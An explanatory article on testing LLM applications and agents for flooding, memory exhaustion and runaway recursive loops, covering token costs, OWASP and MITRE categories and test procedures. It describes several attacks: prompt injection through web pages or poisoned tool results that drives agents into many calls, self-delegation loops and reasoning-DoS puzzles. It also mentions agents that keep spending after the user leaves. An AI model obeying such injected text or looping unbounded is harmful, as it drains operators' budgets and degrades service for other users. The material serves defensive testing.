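# Testing LLM applications with recursive and self-referential inputs: flooding, memory limits and runaway loops

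## What flooding tests and memory-limit probes are

Flooding tests and memory-limit probes check whether an application built on a large language model (LLM) keeps its use of computing power, storage and money within bounds. A flooding test increases the length, number or expansion of inputs until a limit takes effect or the application degrades. A memory-limit probe finds how much one of the application's stores can hold and what happens when it is full. Many of the inputs are recursive, meaning they make a system apply the same operation again to its own result. Others are self-referential, meaning they refer to themselves or to the answer they will produce.

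Suppose a user asks an assistant for five things to pack for a camping trip, then for five sub-items under each, then for five more under each of those. Each request is about the same length, but the fifth calls for 3,125 new lines. A bounded application writes part of the answer, stops at a fixed length or depth, and tells the user that it has stopped, so its operator can work out the maximum cost in advance. An unbounded application calls the model again whenever an answer is unfinished, sending back the growing list each time with no fixed limit. Replies may become very slow, the server may crash, or the operator may not notice until the bill arrives. Both applications could be using the same model, since the difference is in the program around it.

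### Tokens, calls and loops

A model reads and writes text in tokens, each about a short word or part of one, and providers generally bill by the token. The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can take into account at once. OWASP's *LLM04*, an entry in a list of risks that the Open Worldwide Application Security Project first published in 2023, defines the window as covering both input and output. If a model has a window of 100,000 tokens and the conversation already takes up 95,000, only 5,000 remain for the answer. A separate limit, the output cap, is the most tokens a model may write in one call before the serving system cuts it off. If a prompt asks the model to write forever, the cap stops the output of that call but doesn't prevent further calls.

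To write each new token, a model needs intermediate results for all the tokens before it. Serving systems store these results in a key-value (KV) cache, in the memory of the graphics processors (GPUs) that run the model, to avoid recomputing them. The cache grows with every token in the context. Many users' requests usually share the same GPUs, so one very long conversation can leave less memory for the others.

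An agent is a program that calls a model in a loop. The program sends the model a task, and the model's output may include a tool call, which is a request for the program to run a function such as a search or a download. The program runs the function, adds the result to the text so far, and sends everything to the model again. The loop ends when the model produces an answer without a tool call. If it never does, the loop ends only if the programmer has set a step limit (a maximum number of model calls or tool calls per run) or some other stop.

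### Three things called recursion

Writers on this subject use "recursion" for at least three mechanisms, and a limit that stops one may not stop the others.

The packing list is a written request that leads the model to keep writing, without any software calling itself. The output cap limits the length of a single call, and the output continues after that only if the user or the program asks for more. *Beyond DoS*, Sauter's post for the testing company Promptfoo, gives a small example of a test for this, which requests endless repetition and passes if the application responds with fewer than 1,000 characters.

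An agent or a chain of tools can also call itself. MITRE's *Agentic Resource Consumption*, an entry in a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, calls this a self-delegation loop, in which an agent gives itself a task that leads it to give itself another. Each call may be too short to reach the output cap, so a step limit is needed to stop the loop. If every task waits for the one it started, the unfinished tasks also pile up on the stack, the part of memory where a program keeps track of its open function calls. That is presumably why MITRE lists stack overflows among the effects, alongside stalls and excessive resource use.

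Data can also link to itself, as when a folder contains a shortcut to its own parent or a definition in a data format includes itself. Ordinary code that follows every link will never finish, even without a model involved. A step limit does not help either, because the agent is still waiting for a single tool call to return. Programmers have long handled this with a maximum depth, a record of the places the code has already visited, or a timeout.

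One input can set off several of these mechanisms. In one case in MITRE's entry, an attacker asks an agent to write code that turns out to loop forever. The agent runs the code through a tool, but the loop runs in an ordinary interpreter, where neither an output cap nor a step limit can stop it.

OWASP's 2023 phrase "recursive context expansion" is hard to place among them. OWASP describes input that forces the model to "repeatedly expand and process the context window". Taken literally, this cannot happen, since OWASP explains in the same entry that a model's architecture fixes the size of its window. The text inside the window can grow, either because the model keeps writing or because a program keeps feeding its output back in. OWASP does not specify which it means, so anyone testing for recursive context expansion has to decide which to test.

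### Four things called memory

"Memory" is just as loose a word. When a user uploads a very long PDF to a chat application, the host (the machine that runs the application) loads the file into RAM and may also write a copy to disk. The application adds the extracted text to the session history, its record of the conversation so far. The model itself retains nothing of the conversation between calls, so each call has to include whatever part of the history the model is to use, and that text has to fit into the context window. The serving system then processes the text and stores intermediate results for every token in the KV cache.

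These stores fail in different ways:

- When RAM runs out, the operating system may kill the application. A full disk makes writes fail, including those of other programs on the same machine.
- When the text no longer fits the context window, the application may return an error, drop the oldest messages, or resort to compaction, which means replacing old parts of the conversation with a shorter summary. Nothing crashes, but an instruction from early in the conversation may be gone.
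- A full KV cache makes requests wait, or makes the serving system discard some results and compute them again later. Other users notice a delay.
- The session history may have no limit of its own. It can go on growing on disk for weeks while compaction keeps every single call within the window.

A finding that "the application ran out of memory" is therefore incomplete. In one scenario in OWASP's *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption*, an unusually large input causes excessive memory use and may crash the system. The scenario also mentions processor load, so it probably refers to the host's RAM. Elsewhere in the entry, OWASP warns of a stream of inputs that exceed the context window. The load these inputs create depends largely on the program, which can reject an over-long input before the model does any work if it counts tokens first. A team that rents a model through a provider's interface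 cannot inspect the KV cache and will see trouble there only as slow answers or errors, whereas a team with its own GPUs has to size the cache itself.

### Hostile users, hostile documents and accidents

Most of OWASP's scenarios from 2023 involve a hostile user who sends resource-heavy requests so that other users get worse service and the host pays more. In another OWASP scenario, a user asks a harmless question, an LLM-driven tool collects information on the web, and text on one page leads it to request many more pages. This is a form of prompt injection, in which outside text acts as an instruction to the model. MITRE adds poisoned tool data as another route. Agents often connect to outside tools through a common standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP), and whatever a tool returns becomes part of the model's input. Limiting requests per user does little to stop these indirect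 attacks, because the user has sent only one request.

Flooding doesn't always involve an attacker. Eilon Cohen, a researcher quoted by the security company ReversingLabs, points out that one request can turn into dozens or hundreds of operations behind the scenes. He says it makes little difference whether an attacker caused this or an agent got caught in a loop, because either way the budget is gone and service is worse for everyone else. Some tests can therefore do without malicious input. For example, a tool that returns the same harmless error every time is a fair test of an agent's limits.

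### The official names

"Flooding test" and "memory-limit probe" are descriptive names that no standard defines, so a literature search needs most of the related terms below. Sauter uses the similar terms "context window flooding" and "mixed content flooding", the second of which combines text, code and special characters in inputs of varying length. OWASP's *Input threats*, part of a separate guide to AI security, uses the heading "AI resource exhaustion". *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses "resource consumption threats" chiefly for attacks that induce a model to write too much.

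The best-known name comes from OWASP's list of the ten most critical risks for LLM applications, and it has changed. In 2023 the fourth entry was Model Denial of Service. Besides recursive context expansion, it covered streams of input that exceed the context window and floods of inputs that each just reach the window's limit. OWASP replaced it in the 2025 edition with Unbounded Consumption, in tenth place. OWASP kept the floods and the overflowing inputs in the new entry, dropped recursive context expansion as an item, and added denial of wallet, an attack that aims at the victim's bill rather than at an outage. The entry also took in something quite different, the copying of a model by means of large numbers of queries. An application could thus pass every flooding test and still have a problem that OWASP files under Unbounded Consumption. (Sauter, writing about the 2025 change, still lists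 recursive context expansion among her examples, so the phrase has outlived its place in the official text.)

The current edition of OWASP's top 10 list of security risks for LLM applications is dated August 3, 2026 (OWASP, 2026). In OWASP's September announcement (OWASP, 2026), Steve Wilson, who founded the list, describes how its makers tested the community's expertise against thousands of real incidents. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security vendor's summary that quotes the document, the makers collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. They gave a vote among practitioners three quarters of the weight and the incidents one quarter. Unbounded Consumption rose four places to sixth, the largest rise on the list, although Invicti says the largest was Excessive Agency's, which was three places. SC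 Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, an article produced in partnership with OWASP, lists the categories in the same order. Because the vote counted for so much, the rank is better evidence of what practitioners worry about than of how often applications run out of control.

The 2026 entry also shifts the emphasis from outages to what Invicti calls cost asymmetry, where an attacker can set off a great deal of computation while spending almost nothing. Models that write out long reasoning before they answer make a single input more expensive, as do tools connected through MCP. On this view, counting requests is no longer enough, and OWASP asks for token-counting controls, spending caps, and circuit breakers that automatically halt an agent. According to Citadelo's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a summary by a firm that tests applications for security flaws,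 the circuit breakers should limit recursion depth and loops. Recursion has therefore returned to the entry, this time as something for developers to limit. Both earlier editions had already advised a limit on the total number of actions.

MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, classifies the same attacks by the attacker's aim. ATLAS, its catalogue of attacks on AI systems, has one technique for causing outages, *Denial of AI Service*, and another for running up the victim's bill, *Cost Harvesting*. The two overlap because MITRE counts an unavailable service among the possible effects of cost harvesting. A test that records only response times, or only spending, could miss the other kind of damage.

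MITRE divides cost harvesting into three sub-techniques. *Excessive Queries* covers floods of normal requests that each take little compute. *Resource-Intensive Queries* covers very long inputs, requests for very long outputs and prompts that call for complex reasoning, and it would include the packing list if a plain chatbot had to answer it. *Agentic Resource Consumption* (AML.T0034.002) applies to agents and is the only one of the three that explicitly mentions recursion. MITRE lists recursive definitions, repeated instructions presented as separate prompts, and self-delegation among the ways to trap an agent in a loop. D3FEND, MITRE's companion catalogue of defences, reproduces the entry but has not yet linked it to any of the digital objects it uses to match attacks with countermeasures.

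When the fault lies in ordinary code, data that links to itself fits better in MITRE's general catalogue of software weaknesses than in ATLAS. The catalogue has an entry for any product that lets an adversary cause heavy resource consumption without doing equivalent work. MITRE calls this growth in consumption "amplification" and says it is typically non-linear.

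## Why recursive input can cost so much

A language model generates each new token in one pass through a fixed number of layers, whatever the text means, so the work of a call depends on how many tokens the model reads and writes. A paradox such as "This sentence is false" therefore doesn't hang the model by making it switch endlessly between true and false. If a user asks whether the sentence is true, the model reads a dozen or so tokens and writes a reply, as it would to a question about the weather. A model that reasons in writing may write much more before it answers a puzzle, but those tokens count towards the same token limits.

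A model normally stops writing when it produces a stop token, which marks the end of its answer, or when it reaches the output cap. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback*, a page for developers using its Claude models, lists other cases in which the model stops, such as when it calls a tool, declines to answer, writes a phrase the developer chose as a stop signal, or fills the context window.

The context window and output cap limit what one call can cost, so an operator can work out the maximum in advance. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the company's page on its most capable model, lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens and an output cap of 128,000. A call that used all of both would read 922,000 tokens and write 128,000. OpenAI charges $20 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens for prompts that long, so the call would cost about $28, which is a lot for one answer.

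Without a step limit, the number of calls has no ceiling. Anthropic's sample tool-use loop doesn't set a limit, though two other samples on the same page do, of five requests and three attempts. If a developer copies the tool loop unchanged, when it stops depends on the model's output.

### Paying for the same text again

An agent usually sends its whole history with every call. Suppose the first prompt has P tokens and every step adds T more, made up of the model's request and the tool's result. The first call reads P tokens, the second P + T, the third P + 2T, and the Nth P + (N − 1)T. Over N calls, the model reads the first prompt N times. It reads the additions 0 + 1 + 2 + … + (N − 1) times, which comes to N(N − 1)/2. The total is

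N·P + T·N(N − 1)/2 tokens.

Suppose an agent starts with a 1,000-token prompt, adds 2,000 tokens per step, and resends all the earlier text with each call. Ten calls process 100,000 tokens in total, 10,000 from the repeated first prompt and 90,000 from the added text. Fifty calls process 2,500,000 (50,000 + 2,450,000), which is 25 times as many tokens for five times as many calls, although the text is only 99,000 tokens long by the last call. Such a run can go unnoticed partly because no single call looks alarming.

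In *Persistent Billable State*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) derive the same formula for a malicious tool that returns padded results and keeps suggesting another call. They note that legitimate long tasks also incur this cost, since the agent needs its earlier results to continue. An attacker only has to lengthen the results or the task. Keeping the history on the provider's servers does not avoid the charge. OpenAI lets developers continue a conversation by sending only a reference to the previous response, but it still bills all the earlier input tokens in the chain.

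Shortening the history helps. *Agentic Context Management* (2026) compares an agent that resends everything with one that keeps its context within a fixed budget, so that its total cost grows in proportion to the number of turns. With 500 new tokens per turn and a budget of 4,000, resending everything costs about 6 times as much at 100 turns and 13 times as much at 200. Compaction is one way to stay within such a budget, though writing the summaries takes additional model calls. It can also let a runaway agent continue indefinitely, whereas a history that grows without compaction will eventually overflow the context window and may end the run with an error.

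For teams that run their own GPUs, the cost of each call rises faster than the length of the prompt. In the standard design, the model relates each token to all the tokens before it, so that part of the work grows with the square of the prompt's length. Customers of a commercial provider may not pay a higher rate for longer prompts. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists the same rate per token for prompts of 9,000 and 900,000 tokens on most of the company's recent models.

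### The amplification factor and its baseline

Researchers often sum up such a run in one number. Zhang, Xia and colleagues divide all the input tokens of a session by the input tokens of its first call. This is the input amplification factor. In the example it is 100,000 / 1,000 = 100 after ten calls and 2,500,000 / 1,000 = 2,500 after fifty. (The factor is exactly the square of the number of calls here because T is twice P. With other values it would only come close to some multiple of the square.)

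The factor depends heavily on the baseline. Suppose the agent normally finishes this task in five calls that read 25,000 tokens in total. The same fifty-call run has a factor of 100 when measured against that normal run, but about 25 when measured against the 99,000 tokens of text in its last prompt.

The length of the opening prompt can distort comparisons even when the baseline is fixed as the first call. With an opening prompt of 100 tokens, fifty calls read 2,455,000 tokens and the factor is 24,550. An opening prompt with long instructions and many tool descriptions might have 10,000 tokens. Fifty calls then read 2,950,000 tokens, but the factor is only 295. The second application costs more, but looks 83 times safer because its factor is that much lower.

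Zhang, Xia and colleagues started their sessions with a trigger of 2 to 10 tokens and measured factors of up to 14,293, yet the most expensive session they could price cost $3.40. They report dollar costs separately and warn that other papers count output tokens instead of input tokens. A factor of several hundred for output therefore cannot be compared with one of several thousand for input. For an operator, the total number of tokens and the price are usually more useful than any factor.

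### What prompt caching changes

Most of the resent text is identical from call to call, so a provider can use prompt caching, which stores the intermediate results for the start of a prompt and reuses them. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* explains that the cached part can grow with a conversation, as each new call reads the old text from the cache and adds the latest messages to it. The provider doesn't have to process the old text again and passes some of the saving on to the customer.

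How much this saves depends on the model. For Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic charges $4 per million ordinary input tokens, $5 per million to write to the cache and $0.20 per million to read from it. The table applies these prices to the example agent, assuming the cache works perfectly and leaving out output charges.

| Calls | Length of last prompt | Total input tokens | Cost without caching | Cost with caching |
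|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19,000 | 100,000 | $0.40 | $0.11 |
| 50 | 99,000 | 2,500,000 | $10.00 | $0.98 |
| 500 | 999,000 | 250,000,000 | $1,000.00 | $54.80 |

The run stops at about 500 calls because this model has a context window of 1 million tokens, according to Anthropic's *Models overview*. Caching cuts the cost of that run by a factor of about 18, but the growth is still close to quadratic. Going from 50 calls to 500 multiplies the cached bill by 56. *Beyond Context Limits* (2025), which proposes a different serving system, criticizes commercial providers for charging developers several times for tokens that the provider may have processed only once.

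Caching can also fail to save money. Anthropic requires an exact match, so a program that puts the current time at the top of every prompt never reads anything from the cache. By default, an entry expires five minutes after the start of the last call that used it. If an agent waited six minutes for a tool at every step, you would pay to write its whole history to the cache again each time. The fifty-call run would then cost $12.50, more than it would without caching. A test with a dummy tool that responds instantly wouldn't reveal this extra cost.

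Some models also cost more per token once a prompt passes a certain length. Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic's cheapest current model, costs five times as much per token for prompts of more than 100,000 tokens, and tokens read from the cache count towards that length. The example agent would exceed it on its 51st call. OpenAI doubles the input price of GPT-6 Astra for prompts of more than 272,000 tokens, which the agent would exceed on its 137th call.

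Caching does not reduce how much of the context window the text takes up, how many tokens the model writes, or how many tool calls it makes. An agent that sends an email at each of fifty steps still sends fifty emails.

### Branching

A single loop adds one call at a time. When each task can start several others, the count grows far faster. Suppose an agent splits its task into three sub-tasks and gives each to another agent, which does the same, down to five levels below the first. The number of calls, at one per task, is

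1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 + 243 = 364.

In general, with b sub-tasks per task and d levels below the first, the total number of calls is (b^(d+1) − 1)/(b − 1). Two thirds of the calls in this example are on the lowest level, so stopping one level earlier reduces the total to 121. Keeping all five levels but allowing two sub-tasks per task instead of three reduces it to 63.

A step limit applied to each agent separately would not catch this, because every agent makes only one call. The limit has to count calls across the whole tree. Sub-tasks on the same level can also run at the same time, so the 364 calls might take about as long as six calls in a row, and a person watching a spending chart might see nothing until the calls had finished.

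The two kinds of growth multiply each other. If each of the 364 agents ran the ten-call loop described earlier, which reads 100,000 tokens in total, together they would read 36.4 million.

Written lists branch in the same way. If a list starts with 10 items, and each expands into 10 more, and each of those into 10 again, it has 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,110 items. At perhaps 20 tokens per item, that is about 22,000 tokens, which a model with an output cap of 128,000 tokens could write in one call. One more round would bring the list to 11,110 items and over 220,000 tokens. The cap would cut that off, though the program could then request the rest.

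### Memory on the GPU

Length takes up memory as well as money. For a model of the standard design, the KV cache needs this many bytes for each token in the context:

2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension × bytes per value.

The 2 is there because the system stores two lists of numbers, a key and a value, for every key-value head in every layer. The head dimension is the length of each list.

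Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507, an open model that Alibaba released in July 2025, has 94 layers, 4 key-value heads and a head dimension of 128. At 2 bytes per value, each token takes 2 × 94 × 4 × 128 × 2 = 192,512 bytes in the key-value cache. The model's full window of 262,144 tokens takes 50.5 gigabytes.

The model's 235 billion parameters take about 470 gigabytes at the same precision. On a server with eight 80-gigabyte GPUs, that leaves at most 170 gigabytes for everything else, enough for three conversations that fill the window or about 175 conversations of 5,000 tokens. One user with a very long document can therefore displace about fifty others without sending an unusual number of requests.

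Memory use grows in proportion to the length of the context, and a conversation doesn't need a new copy of its cache for every call, so memory use grows more slowly than the bill for resending the history. The formula also gives an upper estimate for many other open models, because some compress the keys and values and some let most layers look back only over recent text. A serving system can also halve the total by storing each number in one byte instead of two. Estimating the size of a cache therefore requires the figures for the exact model and settings in use.

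### Why nobody can predict every run

If an agent can run code, no testing program can always determine correctly whether its run on a given input will end. An agent told to run a program and report the result will finish only if the program does, so a checker that worked for all agents would also work for all programs, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

His argument is itself a piece of self-reference. Suppose a perfect checker existed. A programmer could use it to build a program that asks the checker about itself and then does the opposite, looping forever if the checker predicts that it will stop, and stopping if the checker predicts a loop. Either prediction would be wrong, so the perfect checker cannot exist. Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs versus the Halting Problem*, add a later result, Rice's theorem, which extends this to every non-trivial question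 about what programs do. (Strictly, these theorems concern machines with unlimited memory. A real computer has a finite number of possible states, but far too many for anyone to search.)

*SoK* (2025), a survey of agent security, applies the argument to agents with external memory and recursive tool use, and concludes that quantifying their risk in advance is impossible. That conclusion is too strong, at least for cost. An operator who allows an agent 50 calls to a model with a window of 1 million tokens knows that the calls can process at most 50 million tokens in total, whether or not the agent would ever have finished.

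Because prediction is impossible, there is good reason to set a budget. A budget needs only a counter and a program that refuses the next call when the counter runs out, although code inside a tool still needs its own time limit. A budget will sometimes stop a run that was about to succeed, so the choice of limit matters, and trials of different limits have measured this trade-off.

Prediction can still be useful, because a checker that fails on some programs may do well on the ones that people actually write. Sultan and colleagues gave models 2,328 C programs from a competition for software-checking tools and asked whether each would always stop. Two 2025 models, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 0.97 and 0.96 at spotting programs that might run forever, on a scale where 1 means no misses and no false alarms. They were much worse at proving it. When they correctly said that a program might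 not stop, only about 41% of their answers included a description of the endless path that a separate tool could confirm. Accuracy also fell as the programs got longer. Agents are harder to predict than C programs because an agent's next step may depend on a web page that nobody has read yet.

Loops in agents can still be easy to see in the code. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, built a tool that looks for repeating paths that call a model or add to a store with no effective limit on the repetition. The tool avoids Turing's result because it does not determine whether the agent will halt. In 6,549 collections of agent code, it reported 74 such paths, and the researchers confirmed 68 of them by hand, in 47 projects. Its warnings were therefore usually right, but these figures do not measure how many loops it missed.

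One of Hou and colleagues' examples comes from the open-source project Bisheng. Its code calls a model, adds any web-search request and the matching tool message to the history, and sends the longer history back, repeating this for as long as the model asks for tools. The resent-history calculation applies here, with no upper limit on N. They leave out runs in which an agent keeps working without making progress but the code shows no sign of the problem. An agent that rephrases the same failed search forty times may be running ordinary code, and a tester will only discover the repetition by running it.

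## How to test one application, and what a pass shows

Reading the code will not reveal every loop, so a tester also has to run the application and measure it. Nearly the same procedure works for a plain chatbot and a group of agents. Several steps come from the OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing*, part of OWASP's free guide to AI security, which has detailed procedures for other attacks but none for flooding.

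### Isolation and a spending cap

The tester works on a copy of the application, with made-up data, its own database and its own account at the model provider. The OWASP AI Exchange advises using the same model version, prompts, tools, permissions and configuration as the live application, because otherwise the result may not apply to it. However, the tester replaces tools that act on the outside world with dummies. A dummy email tool, for example, can count the messages it would have sent. It should take about as long to respond as the real one, because slow tools can make prompt caching fail and a faster dummy could hide this.

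A rented model runs on GPUs shared with other customers, so the isolation is incomplete. Testers should keep such floods small and check that the provider permits load tests. They also need permission from the application's owner.

Before the first run, the tester works out what the whole test would cost if every limit in the application failed, then sets a hard spending cap on the test account slightly above that amount. A loop with no natural end has no maximum cost, so the cap is the amount the team is willing to lose. A timer outside the application should kill any run that goes on too long. If the tester's cap or timer ends a run, the application has failed the test, because the live version will have neither.

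### A baseline of ordinary work

The OWASP AI Exchange tells testers to confirm that controls work under normal conditions before attacking them. Otherwise they can't tell a control that fails under attack from one that never worked. Runs under normal conditions also provide the baseline for a flooding test. A tester might choose ten typical tasks, plus the heaviest task a real user could reasonably set, and run each several times. The tester should record input and output tokens, model calls, tool calls, response time, peak RAM, disk growth and cost.

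These figures should come from the provider's usage records and the server's monitoring, not from the replies. A reasoning model can generate thousands of billed tokens that the user never sees, and an agent can make fifty calls and return one line.

The test includes the heaviest legitimate task to catch limits that are too strict. If a new limit stops that task, the team has prevented runaway loops but also broken a legitimate use of the product.

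### Raising one variable at a time

The tester then raises one variable and keeps the others at baseline. The variable is usually input length, the number of repetitions requested, the depth of expansion, the number of turns in a session, the number of parallel sessions or the nesting of uploaded data. Doubling it each time shows how resource use grows. If doubling the number of turns roughly doubles the tokens used in a session, the application is probably trimming its history. If token use roughly quadruples, the application is probably resending the full history each turn. Smaller steps are better near a documented limit, with one run just below it and one just above.

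At every step, the tester notes which limit takes effect first. A long document may hit a file-size limit at the web server, then a token counter in the application, then the model's context window. If the web server rejects the file, the token counter hasn't been tested. It still matters, because long texts can also reach the model through a search tool. To test it, the tester raises the file-size limit in the copy and uploads the document again.

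Some failures appear only when two variables rise together. The GPUs may handle one very long prompt or a hundred short sessions, but not a hundred long sessions. A few runs at the end that raise both variables are worth the money.

After each step, the tester sends an ordinary request and checks whether response time, memory, disk use and the queue of waiting jobs have returned to normal. Closing the browser halfway through a run is a good extra check, because some agents keep working and spending money after the user has left. A second session sends ordinary requests throughout to measure the effect on other users. Conventional testing software can handle much of this. RAND's *Misuse-Resilience Testing* lists JMeter and Gatling, which simulate many users at once, and Toxiproxy, which simulates slow or broken network connections.

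Because a model's output varies, the OWASP AI Exchange recommends that testers report rates rather than a single pass or fail. A fault that occurs in one run in twenty has only a 40% chance of appearing at least once in ten runs (1 − 0.95^10). Ten clean runs are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 26% at the 95% confidence level, and a hundred clean runs with a rate of up to 3%. These calculations assume that the runs are independent, which may not hold if they share a cache or a session store.

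Rare failures can still be expensive. A loop that occurs once in a thousand runs and costs $500 adds an average of 50 cents per run, which may be more than a normal run costs.

### Test families and acceptable outcomes

Before seeing any results, the team should decide which outcomes it will accept. Avoiding a crash is not enough, because an application that silently drops half a document and answers confidently from the rest has also failed. Acceptable outcomes usually include a clean refusal, a partial answer labelled as partial, or a stop with a message.

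| Test | Resource under strain | Signal to watch | Acceptable outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer and longer input | Context window, KV cache | Input tokens per call, and which limit acts first | Refusal before any model call, with the limit stated |
| Request for many repetitions | Output tokens, time | Billed output tokens, including unseen reasoning | Partial answer at the output cap, with no automatic continuation |
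| Deeper expansion of a list or task | Model calls, money | Total calls across all agents and retries | Partial result and a message at the call limit |
| Tool that always returns the same harmless error | Tool calls, money | Repeated calls with the same arguments | Stop after a few attempts, with the error reported |
| Very long session | Session history, context window | Tokens per turn, and whether early instructions still hold | Cost per turn levels off and early rules survive, or the user has to start a new session |
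| Many parallel sessions | KV cache, RAM, job queue | Response time for an ordinary user | New sessions wait or get a refusal while existing ones keep working |
| Nested or self-linking upload | Processor, RAM, disk | Time and peak memory while the program reads the file | Rejection at a fixed depth, with other uploads unaffected |
| Thousands of ordinary sessions | Disk, long-term memory store | Storage, and the length of the first prompt in a new session | Old records expire and both figures level off |

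### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. A travel company's assistant writes packing lists. Its program calls the model once for each heading and asks for five entries, each of which can become a heading. A list with one level therefore takes 1 call, two levels take 6, three take 31 and four take 156. The developers have limited each request to 40 calls, after which the user should receive the list so far and a message that it is incomplete. Each call uses 500 tokens and costs $0.004.

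The tester plans ten runs at each depth. If the limit failed completely, these runs would make 1,940 calls and cost $7.76, so the tester caps spending on the test account at $10.

| Levels requested | Calls needed | Calls made per run | Tokens per run | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 500 | $0.004 |
| 2 | 6 | 6 | 3,000 | $0.024 |
| 3 | 31 | 31 | 15,500 | $0.124 |
| 4 | 156 | 40 in eight runs, 80 in two | 20,000 or 40,000 | $0.16 or $0.32 |

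In all ten of the four-level runs, the user received a partial list with the right message, so a tester who read only the replies would have recorded ten passes. But the usage records show 80 calls in two of the runs. In both, a gateway between the browser and the application timed out after 30 seconds and resent the request, and the program started a new count. The developers had meant to limit calls per request, but the program limited them per attempt. A gateway that retried three times could have turned one request into 160 calls.

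Meanwhile, a second session asked for a one-level list every ten seconds. Responses normally took 2 seconds, but took up to 9 during the four-level runs. The team had set a limit of 5 seconds beforehand, so this is another failure. Response times returned to 2 seconds soon after each run, so recovery was fine.

The developers change the program so that a retry continues the old count. Ten clean runs would be weak evidence that the change works, because a program that still failed two runs in ten would pass all ten about 11% of the time. It would pass thirty in a row only about once in 800 tries, and thirty runs would cost $4.80. Making the gateway time out on purpose is cheaper, because a single run then shows whether the count carries over.

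### Test steps in published guides

In the *Agentic AI Red Teaming Guide*, Huang (2025) and many contributors sort threats to agents into twelve categories and list test steps for each. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, worked on the guide with the OWASP AI Exchange. It is for red teams, people who attack a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses.

Resource exhaustion is one of the twelve and has seven sub-tests. For memory exhaustion, Huang tells testers to open many parallel sessions, give the agent large datasets or "recursive inputs", and hold one long interaction in which memory use gradually rises, while checking whether the application cleans up. He does not define recursive inputs. Since the aim is to cause excessive memory allocation, either a deeply nested file or a task that leads the agent to delegate to itself would be a reasonable choice,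 but the two test different limits.

A separate sub-test in the memory and context category covers memory overflow. The tester floods the agent with data or tasks, then checks whether the memory clean-up keeps the context that matters for security. A tester who watches only for crashes and high bills would pass an agent that had lost an instruction never to delete files without asking.

For groups of agents, Huang recommends introducing a feedback loop, such as one agent writing a paragraph and another returning it for changes every time. The tester observes whether the agents keep repeating the same tasks without resolving anything, and whether the system detects the circular dependency and breaks it.

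The other sub-tests include using up an outside service's quota to see how the agent behaves without it, and checking whether heavy use triggers cost alerts or throttling. Huang also has testers send continuous heavy requests to see whether a circuit breaker halts the system and whether it then recovers. The recovery check is easy to forget, but if the breaker stays open after the flood ends, the system remains unavailable.

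Huang gives no numbers for these sub-tests, such as how many sessions to open, how long to continue, or how much memory use is excessive. A team can use the guide as a checklist, but it has to set its own thresholds. Huang also leaves mitigation out of the guide's scope and warns that some methods are emerging practice rather than established standards. An online summary, *Agentic AI Red Teaming Guide (CSA)*, lists time to containment among the guide's suggested measures. The longer a runaway agent takes to contain, the more it costs. For example, a loop that costs $2 a minute costs $120 if it runs for an hour before anyone stops it.

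The OWASP AI Exchange recommends the guide as the primary method for agents, so its approval is not independent support. It does add some useful steps for testers, who should fill the context window, make tools return errors and leave tasks half finished. If the application searches a collection of documents, they should submit oversized files through every route into the collection, including automatic imports. They should also decide in advance which parts of the system to cover, and report whatever they left untested as a finding.

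Another OWASP project, the *AI Testing Guide*, is still at the incubator stage. It includes a test for resource exhaustion, AITG-INF-02. OWASP groups this test with those for supply-chain tampering and for plugins that exceed their boundaries, and puts tests of what the model writes, such as those for toxic output, in a different group. This division makes sense because the limits that matter most here are usually in the program around the model.

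### What scanners measure

A scanner sends an application many prompts and scores the results automatically. Most scanners began as tools for finding harmful or leaked content. The OWASP AI Exchange reviewed ten open-source tools in 2024 and credited none with covering denial of service. One of the ten, Promptfoo (now part of OpenAI), has since documented several tests for denial of service.

Giskard's *Denial Of Service*, a documentation page from a company that makes testing software, describes two probes. One checks whether a tester can induce an agent to write overly long responses or use excessive computing resources. The other, for agents built on reasoning models, sends plain questions and obfuscated versions of them, with instructions to decode and answer, then compares response times and token counts. Significantly worse results on the obfuscated versions indicate a vulnerability.

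This comparison is more informative than the reply because it measures what the model consumed. But it is relative, and Giskard gives no figure for what counts as significant. Decoding itself takes some tokens, so a moderate rise is normal. A team should also check the absolute numbers, because a rise from 200 tokens to 2,000 may cost only a few cents, while an application that uses 30,000 tokens on both versions would show no difference.

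Promptfoo's *Reasoning DoS Plugin* generates puzzles, nested decisions, game-theory problems and multi-step optimization tasks. Its criteria include whether the application limits computation and whether it answers without unnecessary work. Which work is unnecessary depends on the application. For example, a Sudoku tutor should solve Sudokus. A tester also can't tell from the answer alone whether the model used 500 tokens or 50,000.

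The 1,000-character check in Sauter's post has a similar weakness. A thousand characters of English is roughly 250 tokens, so an application that stops properly at a 2,000-token output cap and tells the user so could fail. An application that makes eighty calls and then returns a short error message would pass. Sauter also suggests repeating a test many times to see whether a rate limit takes effect, which is a fair test of the limit but doesn't measure the cost of each request.

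ZAP, a free scanner for web applications, comes with lists of prompts that induce repetition. According to ZAP's *Fuzz AI Files*, these "hypnosis" prompts test whether a model falls into a repetitive state and leaks its training data. The file describes the expected behaviour for each prompt, but ZAP does not display these notes. A model that repeated one harmless word until it reached the output cap would leak nothing, so the result is weak evidence about resource use.

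Agents are harder for scanners to test because so much happens before the reply. In June 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance published *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming*, a hands-on assessment of Microsoft's open-source red-teaming tool. The Alliance found PyRIT a strong starting point for sending attacks at scale, but concluded that teams testing agents need to see tools, permissions, memory, state changes and downstream effects as well as responses.

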